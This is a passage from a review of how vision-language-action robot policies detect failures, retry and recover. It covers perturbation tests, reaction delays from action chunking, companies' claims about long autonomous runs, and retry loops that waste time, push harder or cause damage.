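FAR's retraining takes 1.5 to 3 seconds on a workstation graphics card. The robot must also finish the failed attempt, which can take ten seconds on the real arm, and return to its starting pose. Updating a VLA policy with billions of parameters would take more computing power. CycleVLA's checks and retries lengthen a run by about 30%, mostly because the policy generates eight samples. In one simulated test in *Backtrack*, the retreat added 5.7 points when the simulator put the arm back instantly and exactly, but only 2.8 when the arm had to physically retrace its path.

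Interrupting an attempt early saves time but risks spoiling one that would have worked. If a method rescues a fraction c of failures and spoils a fraction b of successes, the success rate changes by cF − bS, where F and S are the original failure and success rates. On one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time, so spoiling 1% of those successes would lower the success rate by more than rescuing every failure could raise it.

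Ma and colleagues tested for false alarms by ending each run as soon as the vision-language model predicted a failure. Without false alarms, the success rate would have stayed at 89.3%, but it fell to 79.7%, so the model had flagged about one in nine runs that would have succeeded. They suggest that a model tends to report failure when asked to look for it.

A false alarm needn't ruin the run, though. With π0-FAST, the software in *Backtrack* intervened in 33.7% of the long-task runs, but the policy fails in only 14.7% without help, so more than half of the interrupted runs would probably have succeeded anyway. The method still nearly halved the failures. Longer and more frequent retreats were riskier. One such setting lowered the success rate of π0.5 by 1.9 points, perhaps because the retreats took too much of the available time.

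FAR avoids false alarms by waiting until an attempt is over and then having the simulator or a human observer judge it. A version that looked for failures during the attempt averaged 56.2% across the six settings, compared with 68.3% for plain retries. This version kept sending the robot back to places it had already been, so the robot made little progress.

None of these methods puts the objects back. If the cup has tipped over, the scene is still unfamiliar to the policy after the arm returns to its earlier, familiar position, and the arm may hit the cup again on its way back. Sheng and colleagues calculate that a system that could recognise a failed run on the hammer task and restore the whole scene would gain 19.9 points from one plain re-run, compared with 13.5–15.3 for the methods they tested. Part of that advantage would come from never interrupting a run that would have succeeded.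 A robot in a kitchen can seldom restore the scene, because the policy can also fail at tasks such as standing a tipped cup upright.

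## Perturbation tests in which objects are moved mid-task

In a perturbation test, a person or a machine deliberately disrupts the robot's task while its policy is running. For example, a person might slide a cup away as the gripper approaches, or a simulator might open the gripper when the robot is halfway to a shelf. The experimenter then knows exactly when the problem began, which is often hard to determine from an ordinary rollout.

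### What a test moves, and when

If a cup moves before contact, the policy only has to steer to its new position. If the cup leaves the gripper after the grasp, the policy has to respond to an empty gripper. If the cup moves after the robot has put it down, the policy has to go back to a step it had finished.

In *Imagining Recovery*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) disturb each simulated episode once, in one of four ways. A burst of torque knocks the arm off course, the gripper springs open while carrying an object, the target jumps 12 cm across the table before the gripper reaches it, or the target tips over. The disturbance comes 30%, 55% or 75% of the way through the relevant phase. The researchers measure the length of that phase separately for each policy, so that slow and fast policies face the disturbance at the same stage. They count an episode as a success if the robot completes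 the original task within 600 steps, however many grasps it needs.

Other tests keep the target moving. *Overcoming Dynamics-Blindness* (2026) introduces a simulated picking task in which only the target's motion varies, from steady drift to stop-and-go movement and sudden jumps.

A fair test also has to leave the task possible. In *Back to the Familiar Future* (2026), researchers shift either a real robot's gripper or its target, but keep the target visible and within reach. Tipping some of the objects in the simulated episodes is harder to justify. When Zhang and colleagues had a motion planner try to grasp the objects, it picked up tipped mugs in 64% of trials. A tipped book was too wide for the gripper, so no policy could have grasped it directly.

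Liu and colleagues start the policy in a scene where something has already gone wrong, instead of disturbing the scene mid-task. For a memoryless policy, the main difference is that no old action chunk is still running. A policy with memory would also lack any record of the scene before the failure.

### A block pushed back into place

*Diffusion Policy* (2023) describes an early perturbation test on a small policy that takes no language instruction. A real arm had to push a T-shaped block into a target area and then move to an end zone. When the researchers shifted the block during the final adjustments, the robot started pushing from the opposite side. When they moved the block after the robot had finished pushing and was heading to the end zone, the robot turned back and pushed it into place again, although no demonstration showed this behavior.

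The policy succeeded in 95% of ordinary runs, but the disturbances took place in a separate episode, for which the researchers report no success rate. They also moved pizza dough by hand while a robot poured and spread sauce on it. They describe the reaction as graceful but again give no counts.

A memoryless policy can pass such a test because the current image shows where the block is, and the demonstrations contain many images of a block outside the target area, each paired with a push the policy can copy. It can do this without detecting that the block has moved. Following a moved object is therefore not evidence that the policy recognised a failure or would change its strategy after one.

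Another experiment in *Diffusion Policy* shows how much these abilities can differ. A two-armed robot running a policy trained with the same method unrolled a dog mat in 15 of 20 trials. It failed mainly because it missed the first grasp and then got stuck repeating the same behaviour. On a third task, however, a policy sometimes picked up a mug again after dropping it, a behaviour that was also absent from the demonstrations.

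### How long a robot acts on an old image

A robot that executes a chunk of 50 actions at 50 actions per second can't respond to new camera images for one second unless it replans earlier. If a cup moves during that second, the cameras may record it, but the arm can't adjust until the next chunk.

Computing that chunk takes time too. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) gives the VLA policy of the same name a delay of about 250 milliseconds between the camera image and the action chunk. The policy's control rate of 50 commands per second is therefore a poor indicator of how quickly it can respond to a change.

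Let L be the time the policy takes to compute a chunk of actions, H the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk, and f the number of actions per second. *VLALagBench* (2026) distinguishes between synchronous robots, which pause while the policy computes, and asynchronous ones, which keep executing the current chunk. The delay in responding to a moved cup is longest when the cup moves just after the camera takes a picture. A synchronous robot then computes a chunk from the old picture, executes it, and computes another before it can respond, so the delay is 2L + H/f. For an asynchronous robot that has the next chunk ready just as the current one ends, the delay is at most L + H/f. The table uses L = 0.25 seconds and f = 50.

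| Actions executed per chunk | Longest delay, synchronous | Longest delay, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5 s | 1.25 s |
| 25 | 1.0 s | 0.75 s |
| 15 | 0.8 s | 0.55 s |

Suppose an asynchronous robot moves its gripper towards a cup at 20 cm per second, and somebody slides the cup away when the gripper is 15 cm from it. The gripper reaches the cup's old position in 0.75 seconds. With 15 actions per chunk, the robot can change course at least 4 cm before that point. With 50 actions per chunk, it may close its gripper at the cup's old position before any image of the moved cup has an effect. The policy then has to recover from a missed grasp instead of just following the cup, so the test measures a different ability.

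A robot can also start computing a new chunk as soon as the previous one is ready, which reduces the longest delay to 2L, or half a second in this example. *DynamicVLA* (2026) combines overlapping computation with a rule that discards outdated actions. On its simulated tasks with moving objects, the success rate was 30.3% with neither technique, 36.1% with the discarding rule alone and 39.7% with overlapping computation alone.

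*FASTER* (2026) reduces computing time by producing the first actions of a chunk before the rest are ready. But according to *What Makes a VLA Reactive* (2026), faster computation alone doesn't guarantee a better response, because the timing of the actions and the continuity between chunks also matter. With very short chunks, a robot may keep changing its plan, as the BEHAVIOR robot did in a doorway. *Diffusion Policy* found eight actions per chunk best for most of its tasks. Eight actions would take 0.8 seconds on its block-pushing robot, which receives ten commands per second.

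### When the target moves before contact

In Zhang and colleagues' simulated tests, most policies failed to follow a visible object when it was moved. The table shows success on ten long LIBERO tasks, with each figure based on 600 episodes.

| Policy | Arm knocked | Object dropped while carrying | Target moved 12 cm | Target tipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 37.0% | 65.0% | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| X-VLA | 60.5% | 51.2% | 6.2% | 9.7% |
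| VLA-Adapter | 21.3% | 65.0% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 18.7% | 65.0% | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 15.7% | 46.0% | 16.3% | 15.5% |
| RobustVLA | 13.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA | 3.3% | 41.3% | 3.2% | 3.3% |

Zhang and colleagues don't report success rates without disturbances on these tasks, so the table can't show exactly how much each disturbance lowered success. The drop must be large for at least some policies, since OpenVLA-OFT completed 95–98% of ordinary LIBERO tasks in Liu and colleagues' tests.

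One likely reason is that the policies have partly memorised object positions. The policy in *LIBERO-PRO* that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing also made nearly the same movement when its instruction was a string of random letters. A policy that depends this much on a familiar path may keep following it after the target has moved, even with a clear view of the new position.

X-VLA was the best policy after the arm was knocked and one of the worst after the target moved. It outputs 30 gripper positions and executes them all before using a new image, which takes about 1.5 seconds at LIBERO's usual rate. The positions are absolute, so an arm that has been pushed aside still heads for the next one. That could explain the difference in results, and it would mean that a robot can pass the knock test while making little use of its cameras.

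π0.5 succeeded less often when the object was moved later in the approach. Its success rate fell from 51.0% for the earliest moves to 43.5% for the middle stage and 37.0% for the latest. With 200 episodes at each stage, the difference between the earliest and latest is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The decline fits the reaction-time argument, but it may also occur because a late move leaves the arm in a less familiar position relative to the target.

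Zhang and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm in a way that rules out reaction time as an explanation for its failures when objects are moved. They fine-tuned the policy on 100 demonstrations for each of three skills, and it succeeded in 19 or 20 of 20 undisturbed trials per skill. In the trials with moved objects, the software froze the arm partway through the task while an operator moved all three objects on the table. The policy received a fresh view of the scene before continuing, but it succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials. After a sudden knock to the arm, it succeeded in 9 of 20.

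The starting layout varied between trials, so the policy could evidently find objects in different places when it began from a normal position. It may have struggled because its demonstrations never showed a half-finished reach with the object somewhere else. The operator could also have put some objects in unusually difficult places.

Zhang and colleagues' recovery system, CoRe, supports the first explanation. It detects unusual activity inside the policy's network and uses synthetic images to predict how the policy would continue from an earlier, familiar state. It then moves the arm and any relevant objects back into a suitable arrangement. With CoRe, the real robot succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after the objects had moved and 17 of 20 after a knock. In the simulated tests, CoRe raised π0.5's average success rate from 43.5% to 88.2%, but the software put the objects back directly. Allowing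 for grasps a real arm would miss, the estimated success rate is 81.9%.

CoRe therefore solves the problem partly by undoing the disturbance. In 11 of 13 real recoveries after an operator rearranged the table, the robot put back only the object named in its instruction. This helps complete the task, but a person who moved a cup on purpose might not want the robot to move it back first.

Objects that keep moving are even harder to handle. *Towards Generalizable Robotic Manipulation in Dynamic Environments* (2026) tested policies trained only on static scenes. One of them, π0.5, hit a moving block with a hammer in 23% of attempts and pressed a moving bell in 1%. Training on motion helps, but disturbances still cause many failures. The policy in *DynamicVLA* succeeded in 65.0% of simulated runs with unfamiliar motion, but in 26.5% when the test added disturbances.

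### When the object leaves the gripper

Taking a cup out of a closed gripper should be a harder test than moving it before contact, because the policy has to detect that the gripper is empty and then open it. It could detect this from the wrist camera's image or the distance between the fingers, for example.

The simulated results are compatible with this, even though all seven policies did better after dropping an object than after the target had moved 12 cm. The simulator caused the drop by opening the gripper so, as in Liufu and colleagues' recovery test, it performed the step that copying policies often fail to learn.

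Some dropped objects may also have landed close to their destination, or even inside it, especially if they fell late in the carrying phase. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 54.5% for early drops and 73.0% for late ones, but this measure doesn't distinguish a convenient landing from a second grasp.

In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency*, Galanti, Shah and Dao (2026) disturbed a real arm in four ways, with five trials each. They compared three systems: π0.5, a motion planner that never checks its progress, and Pigey, in which a vision-language model directs both π0.5 and the planner.

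| Disturbance | π0.5 alone | Planner alone | Pigey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tape moves during the reach | 2/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Container disappears when the gripper touches it | 0/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 |
| An object lands on the plate meant for a doll | 0/5 | 0/5 | 4/5 |
| Bowl moves after the robot releases the doll | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |

π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on simple, undisturbed tasks, so it could control the arm well enough. But it had no undisturbed trials of the same four instructions, which makes its failures hard to interpret. The plate task, for example, told the robot to use an empty plate if there was one and otherwise an empty bowl. π0.5 also failed all 20 trials of a separate set of tasks that required choosing an object by a description, such as the smallest one, without any disturbance.

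The container task comes closest to testing what happens when an object vanishes from a closed gripper, but the experimenter removed the container on contact, perhaps before the fingers had closed. The same doubt applies to Kalashnikov and colleagues' tennis-ball test. Pigey detects an empty grasp from the width of the gripper, then observes the scene again and plans a new grasp. After a second failure, it switches from the planner to π0.5. Pigey's success shows that checking a grasp is useful, but not that π0.5 learned to check its own, because the planner makes most of the grasps.

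Even a clean version of this test wouldn't show whether a policy changes a bad strategy. If somebody takes a cup from the gripper and puts it back on the table, the first grasp was good, so the policy should repeat it. Testing for a change of strategy requires a first attempt that fails for a reason not visible in the current image, as with the fridge door in *MEM*.

### Staged videos and scheduled trials

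Google DeepMind presented Gemini Robotics in March 2025 with several videos. In the announcement, *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, Parada writes that the policy "quickly replans and carries on" if an object slips or somebody moves an item, but gives no number of trials. The generalisation tests in *Gemini Robotics* cover 85 tasks, but they change the objects, their positions or the instruction before the robot starts.

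*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a different design for the newest version, in which a separate reasoning model tracks progress, directs the VLA policy and lets the robot correct itself when a step fails. This design resembles Pigey, so a recovery on video could come from the reasoning model rather than the policy. The announcement again reports no disturbance trials.

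In August 2025, Toyota Research Institute (2025) and Boston Dynamics released a video of the humanoid robot Atlas packing and sorting objects. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that engineers closed the lid of a box and slid the box across the floor during the task, and Atlas had to adjust. The video is good evidence that the robot can respond to these two disturbances, but it can't show how often, because the companies chose both the disturbances and the recording. For example, a robot that recovers only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of recovering in at least one of ten takes.

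Scheduled trials fix the disturbance in advance and count every run, which is difficult to do by hand. *DynamicVLA* leaves out disturbance trials on real robots because the force and contact are hard to repeat for each policy. Zhang and colleagues solved part of this problem by recording each random knock and replaying it in a second trial with the same layout, with CoRe used in only one of the two trials.

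For *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Toyota Research Institute researchers ran blind, randomised comparisons with 50 real rollouts per task, policy and condition. They tested the policies in normal conditions and after changes to the objects or the robot's workstation. Policies pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned on one coped better with the changes than policies trained on a single task. In simulation, the pretrained policies were clearly better on 3 of 16 tasks in normal conditions and on 10 of 16 in changed conditions.

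The same method would suit mid-task disturbances, where chance can strongly affect results from small samples. π0.5 succeeded in two of five trials with the moving tape, which is compatible with a true success rate of 12% to 77% (the 95% Wilson interval). For 4 successes in 20 trials, the range is 8% to 42%, and even for 25 in 50 it is 37% to 63%. A test with 50 trials can therefore reveal a collapse in success rate after a disturbance, but it could easily miss a ten-point difference between two policies.

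## Company demonstrations and deployments

A laboratory test of a robot may have 20 or 50 trials, while companies report runs that last whole working days and cover hundreds of items in a row, and they often add that the robot recovers from its own mistakes. These long runs are good evidence that a robot is reliable but weaker evidence about retries, because companies mostly count finished items and human interventions and leave out the failed attempts in between.

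### A day of espresso

Physical Intelligence's best-known long runs, published in November 2025, used π∗0.6, the policy the company trained with RECAP. Amin and colleagues report that the robot made espresso drinks from 5:30am to 11:30pm, folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home, and assembled and labelled 59 boxes that a factory uses for chocolates.

The reported durations differ. From 5:30am to 11:30pm is 18 hours, but the research paper on π∗0.6 gives 13 hours for espresso and over two hours for laundry. Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence also gives 13 hours for espresso, but four for laundry, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Training General Robots for Any Task*. The robot may have been idle for part of the day, and there may have been more than one laundry run. The company says the runs had no interruptions but doesn't define "interruption", so it's unclear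 whether refilling the coffee beans, for example, would count as one.

Springenberg says he was most impressed to see the policies "recover from lots of different failures and basically just keep going". The company gives no count of these failures, but it links to real-time versions of the videos, in which viewers could count the missed grasps.

The training is better documented than the failures. Springenberg says the robot at first pressed the coffee grounds so hard that it almost lifted itself off the table, because the people who recorded the demonstrations had wanted to be sure the grounds were flat. Between 30 and 50 episodes with human corrections made it press much more gently. A similar number of corrections could also teach it a particular way to recover, so the recoveries in the long runs may be due as much to the operators as to the reward.

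### Hundreds of misses without an interruption

The company's own success rates imply that some attempts in these runs failed. In the shorter tests, π∗0.6 succeeded at making espresso in a little over 90% of attempts, each limited to 200 seconds. A robot working for 13 hours without a break would make at least 234 attempts, and about 23 of them would fail at a 90% success rate. At the same rate, 59 finished boxes would take about 66 attempts. These failures don't have to interrupt the run, as long as the robot can start the next drink or box.

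Successful attempts can include failures. Suppose each item takes ten grasps, each try at a grasp succeeds 80% of the time, and an operator steps in only after five misses in a row. Over 200 items, the robot would miss about 500 times. But the chance of five misses in a row is 0.2⁵, or 0.032% per grasp, so the operator would help only 0.64 times on average. The robot would have a 53% chance of finishing all 200 items without help.

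This calculation treats the tries as independent. If a miss makes another miss more likely, as most of the measurements so far suggest, the same 500 misses would include more long sequences of misses, and the robot would need help more often. Many hours without help are therefore some evidence that the robot rarely gets stuck for good, but they don't show whether it changed its grasp after a miss or repeated the same one until it happened to work.

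### When a person steps in

*The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) contains two reports, each written by a company that uses Physical Intelligence's policies for paying customers. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. Weave's robots fold laundry, and its report covers a laundromat in San Francisco.

Ultra writes that in rare cases π0.6 recovers more intelligently than earlier versions and "selects from a more diverse pool of strategies", with "higher commitment" to the one it picks. This is a qualitative observation, and Ultra gives no counts. It also writes that people step in when the policy has trouble, to make sure orders are correct.

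The two statements are compatible, since the policy may handle some rare cases and not others. But it isn't clear that the first one describes a robot changing its approach when it retries. A robot that picks up a soft bag one way and a stiff box another way has varied strategies, even if it never switches between them after a miss. Commitment is also ambiguous, because it helps a robot that keeps wavering between two plans but puts a robot in a repetition loop if the plan doesn't work.

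Human help also makes it hard to detect when a policy is stuck in a loop of failed retries. If an operator takes over after the second miss, the records contain a single intervention, whether the policy would have succeeded on the third try or kept missing for an hour.

Ultra's main figure for human help is 96.4% autonomy over a full shift. If this is a share of time, which is how Weave measures autonomy, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That could mean 17 interventions of a minute each or 69 of 15 seconds. Time a robot spends repeating a failed action before anyone helps would normally count as autonomous. For example, a robot that keeps missing the same item for 60 seconds and then gets 15 seconds of help would count as 80% autonomous over those 75 seconds, although it achieved nothing by itself.

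The varied strategies may also come from the interventions, which Ultra says continuously produce new data for the next version of the policy. When an operator deals with a jammed bag in a new way, the correction is recorded and a later policy can copy it.

Weave comes closer to counting retries by reporting how many times per laundry load the robot missed two or more grasps in a row, as well as the number of interventions. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the pretraining data for π0.6, these sequences of misses fell by 42% and interventions fell by 50%.

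Better first grasps could explain most of the 42% fall in sequences of consecutive misses. If every try misses with probability m, the chance of two misses in a row is m², so m has to fall by only 24% to produce that drop, even if the robot behaves no differently after a miss. Fewer repeated misses still make the robot more useful to a laundromat. The number of interventions per sequence fell by only about 14%, and operators also intervene for other reasons, such as an untidy fold. Weave's measure doesn't include the length of a sequence, so two misses in a row count the same as twenty.

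### π0.7 and the air fryer

Physical Intelligence claims that π0.7, from April 2026, matches the speed and robustness of π∗0.6 without separate training for each task. In its most direct description of the model's failed attempts, Ai and colleagues told the robot only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It completed only part of the task "after a few false starts", which they don't explain.

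The robot did much better when a person coached it with instructions for each step, such as opening the air fryer or picking up the sweet potato. Coaching, like other human help, can conceal a failure to retry. If the robot fails to open the air fryer and the coach repeats the instruction, the coach has decided to try again. The team later used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy to give the instructions, and it worked about as well as live coaching. If coaches did repeat instructions after failures, that policy may have learned to do the same.

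Ai and colleagues score most tasks by the result. In box folding, the robot succeeds if it folds the box correctly without major damage, no matter how many times it restarts a fold. One exception is searching a set of drawers for an object, where the robot earns a point only if it opens the right drawer on the first try.

π0.7 had plenty of recoveries to learn from. Its training data include failed episodes, human interventions, and runs that π∗0.6 made during its RL training. Performance fell when the team left out the runs that earlier policies had made by themselves, and it also fell when the team left out the labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Neither experiment measured what the robot did after a miss.

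The company's prompt could make the policy retry more or less often. The prompt specifies top quality, no mistakes, and a run shorter than about 85% of the recorded ones. Ai and colleagues note that faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes. A policy that imitates the fastest episodes may therefore have fewer retries to copy. The mistake label, however, applies to one segment of an episode. If the annotators mark only the missed grasp, the regrasp that follows keeps the label "no mistake", and prompting for no mistakes favours imitating it. One could test this by changing a single part of the prompt just after a miss and counting how often the robot tries again.

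### Generalist's streaks and regrasps

Generalist, a robotics company that trains its own policies from scratch, makes bolder claims about recovery. It pretrained GEN-1, released in April 2026, on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, then added about an hour of robot data for each task. The company reports 99% success on several tasks and long streaks without intervention: 86 T-shirts, 200 folded boxes, over 200 serviced robot vacuums and over 1,800 packed blocks.

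A policy that succeeds 99% of the time has a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row, so it would need seven or eight runs on average to do it once. Generalist doesn't state how many runs it recorded. The streak of 1,800 blocks is more impressive, because it would be practically impossible at 99%. Either the robot is much more reliable than that with blocks, or a run without intervention can include failures that the robot repaired or left behind.

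Generalist shows most of the long runs at 50 times normal speed. At that speed, a five-second regrasp lasts a tenth of a second, or three frames of ordinary video, so viewers can't realistically count the regrasps. The shorter clips run at normal speed.

The most specific description of a retry is Generalist's account of a robot that sorts car parts. If something knocks a washer out of position in its gripper, the robot may put the washer down and grasp it again, push it partly into a slot to get a better grip, or use its other hand. Generalist doesn't report how often each strategy works, or whether the robot tries another when the first fails. It also describes GEN-1 as a system with many components besides the network, so some of the behaviour may come from other software.

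GEN-1.5 followed in August 2026. According to Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, it can copy a new task from a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, and succeeds 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks. The demonstration takes up part of the policy's 30-second memory, leaving at least 18 seconds for recent observations, which is enough to hold one or two failed grasps.

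In one example, the policy received one demonstration of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it. It combined them into one task and added regrasps and recoveries that neither demonstration contained. Generalist says the policy corrects its own mistakes more often than GEN-1 did, and that this behaviour gets stronger with less fine-tuning. This fits the view of Black and colleagues that recoveries come from varied pretraining data, in which case too much fine-tuning on clean data could gradually remove them. Generalist gives no counts that would test this view.

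A regrasp that is missing from the demonstrations may still be common in the pretraining data. Generalist trained its model on randomly chosen stretches of activity in homes, warehouses and factories, where people often fumble and try again. The Chinese press report *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (华尔街见闻) also attributes the untaught movements to repetitions, mistakes and recoveries in the human recordings.

It would be difficult to rule out that the training data contained similar retries. When Generalist looked for precedents for a robot that swept a block with unfamiliar tools, it searched text descriptions of 1.9 million scenes. A search like that can find similar tasks, but probably not a two-second regrasp in the middle of another task. Ai and colleagues had not deliberately collected data for their air fryer task, and it took them a long search to find two episodes in which a robot closed an air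 fryer.

Generalist also acknowledges that a robot that improvises may do things its user doesn't want. One version of GEN-1.5, fine-tuned only to put a single block in a bowl, sometimes started sorting blocks by colour.

### What the companies disclose

Google DeepMind released its newest VLA policy on November 10, 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as an improvement in dexterity, reliability and safety, and InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also claims faster learning. These claims are too general to show that the policy is better at retrying after failure.

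The other claims come with more detail, though nobody reports the number of failed attempts.

| Policy | What the company counts | Human help | Video | Likely source of recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π∗0.6, long runs | 50 laundry items, 59 boxes | "Without interruption" | Hours long, available in real time | Demonstrations, corrections and RL |
| π0.6 at Ultra | Success rate, items per hour | 3.6% of a shift; number of interventions not given | Continuous shot of a full shift | Pretraining, perhaps operators' interventions |
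| π0.6 at Weave | Change in sequences of two or more misses | Interventions per load, down 50% | Continuous shot | Pretraining that includes Weave's data |
| π0.7 | Success rate, task progress, throughput | Coaching in some tests | Individual tasks | Labelled failures, interventions and RL runs |
| GEN-1 | Items in a row, success rate | None in the runs shown | Long runs mostly at 50 times normal speed | Human recordings, RL and human guidance |
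| GEN-1.5 | Success rate on ten tasks | Not given | Individual tasks | Human recordings |

None of the companies cites an outside test of these claims. Ultra and Weave are separate from their supplier, but they chose what to measure and published the results on its website. Outside researchers have tested the older π0.5 many times, with less favorable results, such as 8 recoveries in 26 opportunities on the SO-101 arm. Similar tests of newer policies should now be easier because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers fine-tune its latest policies and run them on their own robots.

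### Failures that 20 trials miss

The companies have good reason to favor long runs. Karol Hausman, also of Physical Intelligence, considers how long robots can work without failing the main obstacle to using them, and a short video can't show that. He points out in the interview with Sequoia Capital that anyone filming a robot can "keep on recording until you get the perfect shot".

Short tests also miss rare problems. For example, the stuck-together flattened boxes that π∗0.6 learned to separate came in a new shipment of poorly perforated cardboard. Springenberg says a simulation would probably have supplied neat single sheets, so the problem would never have come up.

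A problem that affects one item in 100 has an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 trials and a 13% chance of not appearing in 200. If a robot completes 20 trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. After 200 such trials, the upper limit is 1.5%.

These figures assume that the trials are representative of the robot's future work. The sheets stuck together because the supplier's cardboard had changed, and a longer run with the old cardboard wouldn't have revealed the problem. For the same reason, 1,800 identical blocks at one table may be less informative than 200 orders from several warehouses. Once a company has trained its policy on a rare failure, later recoveries from that failure show that the training worked, but not that the policy can handle new kinds of failure.

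Deployments could also produce much better data on retries than laboratories have. A 1% failure rate over 10,000 warehouse orders would give 100 failures, about three times as many as each policy had on the SO-101 arm. The company would have to log every missed grasp and what the robot did next. For a random sample of harmless failures, its operators would also have to wait a minute before helping, to see whether the robot recovers on its own.

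## Endless, escalating and damaging retries

A robot that nobody interrupts may keep trying long after it has lost any real chance of success. A gripper that closes on air every ten seconds only wastes time, but an arm that presses harder or reaches further on each attempt can break something. Even gentle attempts can cause damage when repeated, for instance by denting a box a little more each time or overheating a motor.

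A limit that works against one of these hazards may miss another. A time-out ends a harmless loop, but it won't stop a cup from breaking in the first second. Researchers have documented loops many times. They have documented damage only occasionally, often in a sentence about excluded trials, and there is almost no evidence on whether learned policies press harder with each attempt.

### Loops that waste time

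*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) describes a retry loop on a home-built SO-101 arm. The arm practised moving a cube into a tray and back out without anyone resetting the scene. It used one ACT policy for each direction, and a simple program chose between them by checking where the cube was. Late in a ten-minute session, the arm twice hovered 1–2 cm above the cube without grasping it while running the policy for taking it out. Because the cube was still in the tray, the program chose the same policy again. Telrandhe and Sharma write that the loop would have continued indefinitely, at 48 seconds per attempt. Over the whole session, failed attempts took up 56% of the time in which a policy controlled the arm.

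Here the policy repeated its mistake while the program outside it kept making the same choice. Loops can also arise within a single rollout. This happened in most failed trials of the earlier SO-101 benchmark, and in MEM when the robot kept washing a plate without access to its recent images.

Extra time doesn't necessarily help. *MotorMind* (2026) used a general vision-language model to control the robot. Average success was 66.7% with a limit of either 300 or 450 seconds, 50.0% with 900 seconds, and 60.0% with an hour. The differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that longer limits improved success.

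VLA policies usually have no command for giving up. Some other systems can give up, but they differ greatly in how readily they do so. *RoboARC* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models on physical puzzles. Astra, Sol and Argon used up their whole budget in 82–94% of failed runs, and they gave up in none of the failed runs that the researchers labelled. Three other models gave up in 54–86% of failed runs, and the most common stated reason was that time was running out. Astra and Sol also had the highest success rates, so persistence isn't simply a fault.

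A retry loop can also make the task harder. *VLCP* (2026) describes a robot controlled by code that a vision-language model keeps rewriting. At least one grasp failed in 55 of 75 episodes, and the robot recovered in 27.3% of those. Sometimes several near-misses in a row nudged the object and used up the budget before the robot could lift it.

### How an arm comes to push harder

Many robot arms behave as if a spring connected the gripper to the position the policy commands. The force is F = k × e, where k is the spring's stiffness and e is the distance between the gripper and its target. If the target is 4 cm behind an obstacle and the stiffness is 500 N/m, the arm pushes with 500 × 0.04 = 20 N, about the weight of two kilograms. The spring also stores energy, ½ke², or 0.4 J here, which can make the arm lurch forward if the obstacle suddenly gives way. Doubling the distance doubles the force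 and quadruples the energy.

Whether the force grows depends on what the policy outputs. If it outputs absolute positions and the image doesn't change, it keeps commanding about the same position, and the force stays near 20 N. But if it outputs movements that the controller adds to the previous target, the target keeps advancing while the arm stands still. At 2.6 cm per second, the target would be 26 cm past the obstacle after ten seconds, and the force would be 130 N if nothing limited it.

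*Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (Cufino, Mariniello and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that adds up movements in this way, and therefore caps the distance at 5 cm. At a stiffness of 500 N/m, this cap would limit the force to 25 N. In one test, a real arm pushed a small metal nut along a groove against six levels of friction. With the ordinary controller, it succeeded in every trial at the two easiest levels, which required about 17 and 27 N, but in only one of five trials at 31 N and in none at 41 N or more. The policy kept commanding motion while the arm was stuck, but the cap stopped the force from growing.

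Cufino and colleagues then added software that stiffens the arm when it stalls. The force reached about 63 N at the hardest level. If the arm stalled again, the software continued from the stiffness it had already reached. This deliberate escalation raised success from 52% to 90% across the groove task and a bottle-opening task, with no change to the learned policy. The software detects only that the arm is moving more slowly than commanded, so it can't distinguish a stiff nut from a trapped hand. Cufino and colleagues say the method doesn't yet suit tasks with unexpected obstacles.

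Learned policies can press too hard within a single attempt. *Force2Act* (2026) describes a policy, ManiFlow, that had learned to push a box along a flat table. On a slope, it pressed far harder than in its demonstrations because its target was still below the raised top of the box. In *Never Too Late for Force* (2026), a policy that relied on cameras alone sometimes kept pushing a book after it was fully inserted in a shelf. *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025) counted the times a robot didn't react to a large contact force while pulling objects out of clutter. This happened 412 times with a policy that had no force sensing and 22 times with one that received force readings.

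None of these studies compares the peak force on the first, second and third attempts. In theory, a memoryless policy should escalate little, because it can press harder only if something it currently senses has changed, such as the position of the object. A policy with memory could learn to escalate if operators pressed harder after failures in its training data. RL could also favour escalation if pressing harder works and the reward doesn't penalise force. Amin and colleagues' warning about aggressive movements concerns a setting that engineers choose, so it isn't evidence that force grows after failure. Researchers could test for escalation directly by locking a drawer, letting the policy keep pulling, and recording the force of each pull.

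### Small harms that add up

If every attempt has a 2% chance of breaking a cup, ten attempts have an 18% chance of breaking it (1 − 0.98¹⁰), even if the attempts don't get rougher.

The best-documented damage is to the robots. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a system that tests policies on real arms around the clock, running about 850 episodes in 24 hours. Of 50 episodes examined closely, many ended with a motor failure after the arm hit something hard. After eight hours of continuous testing, the motors overheated and the scores began to drift, so the system now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

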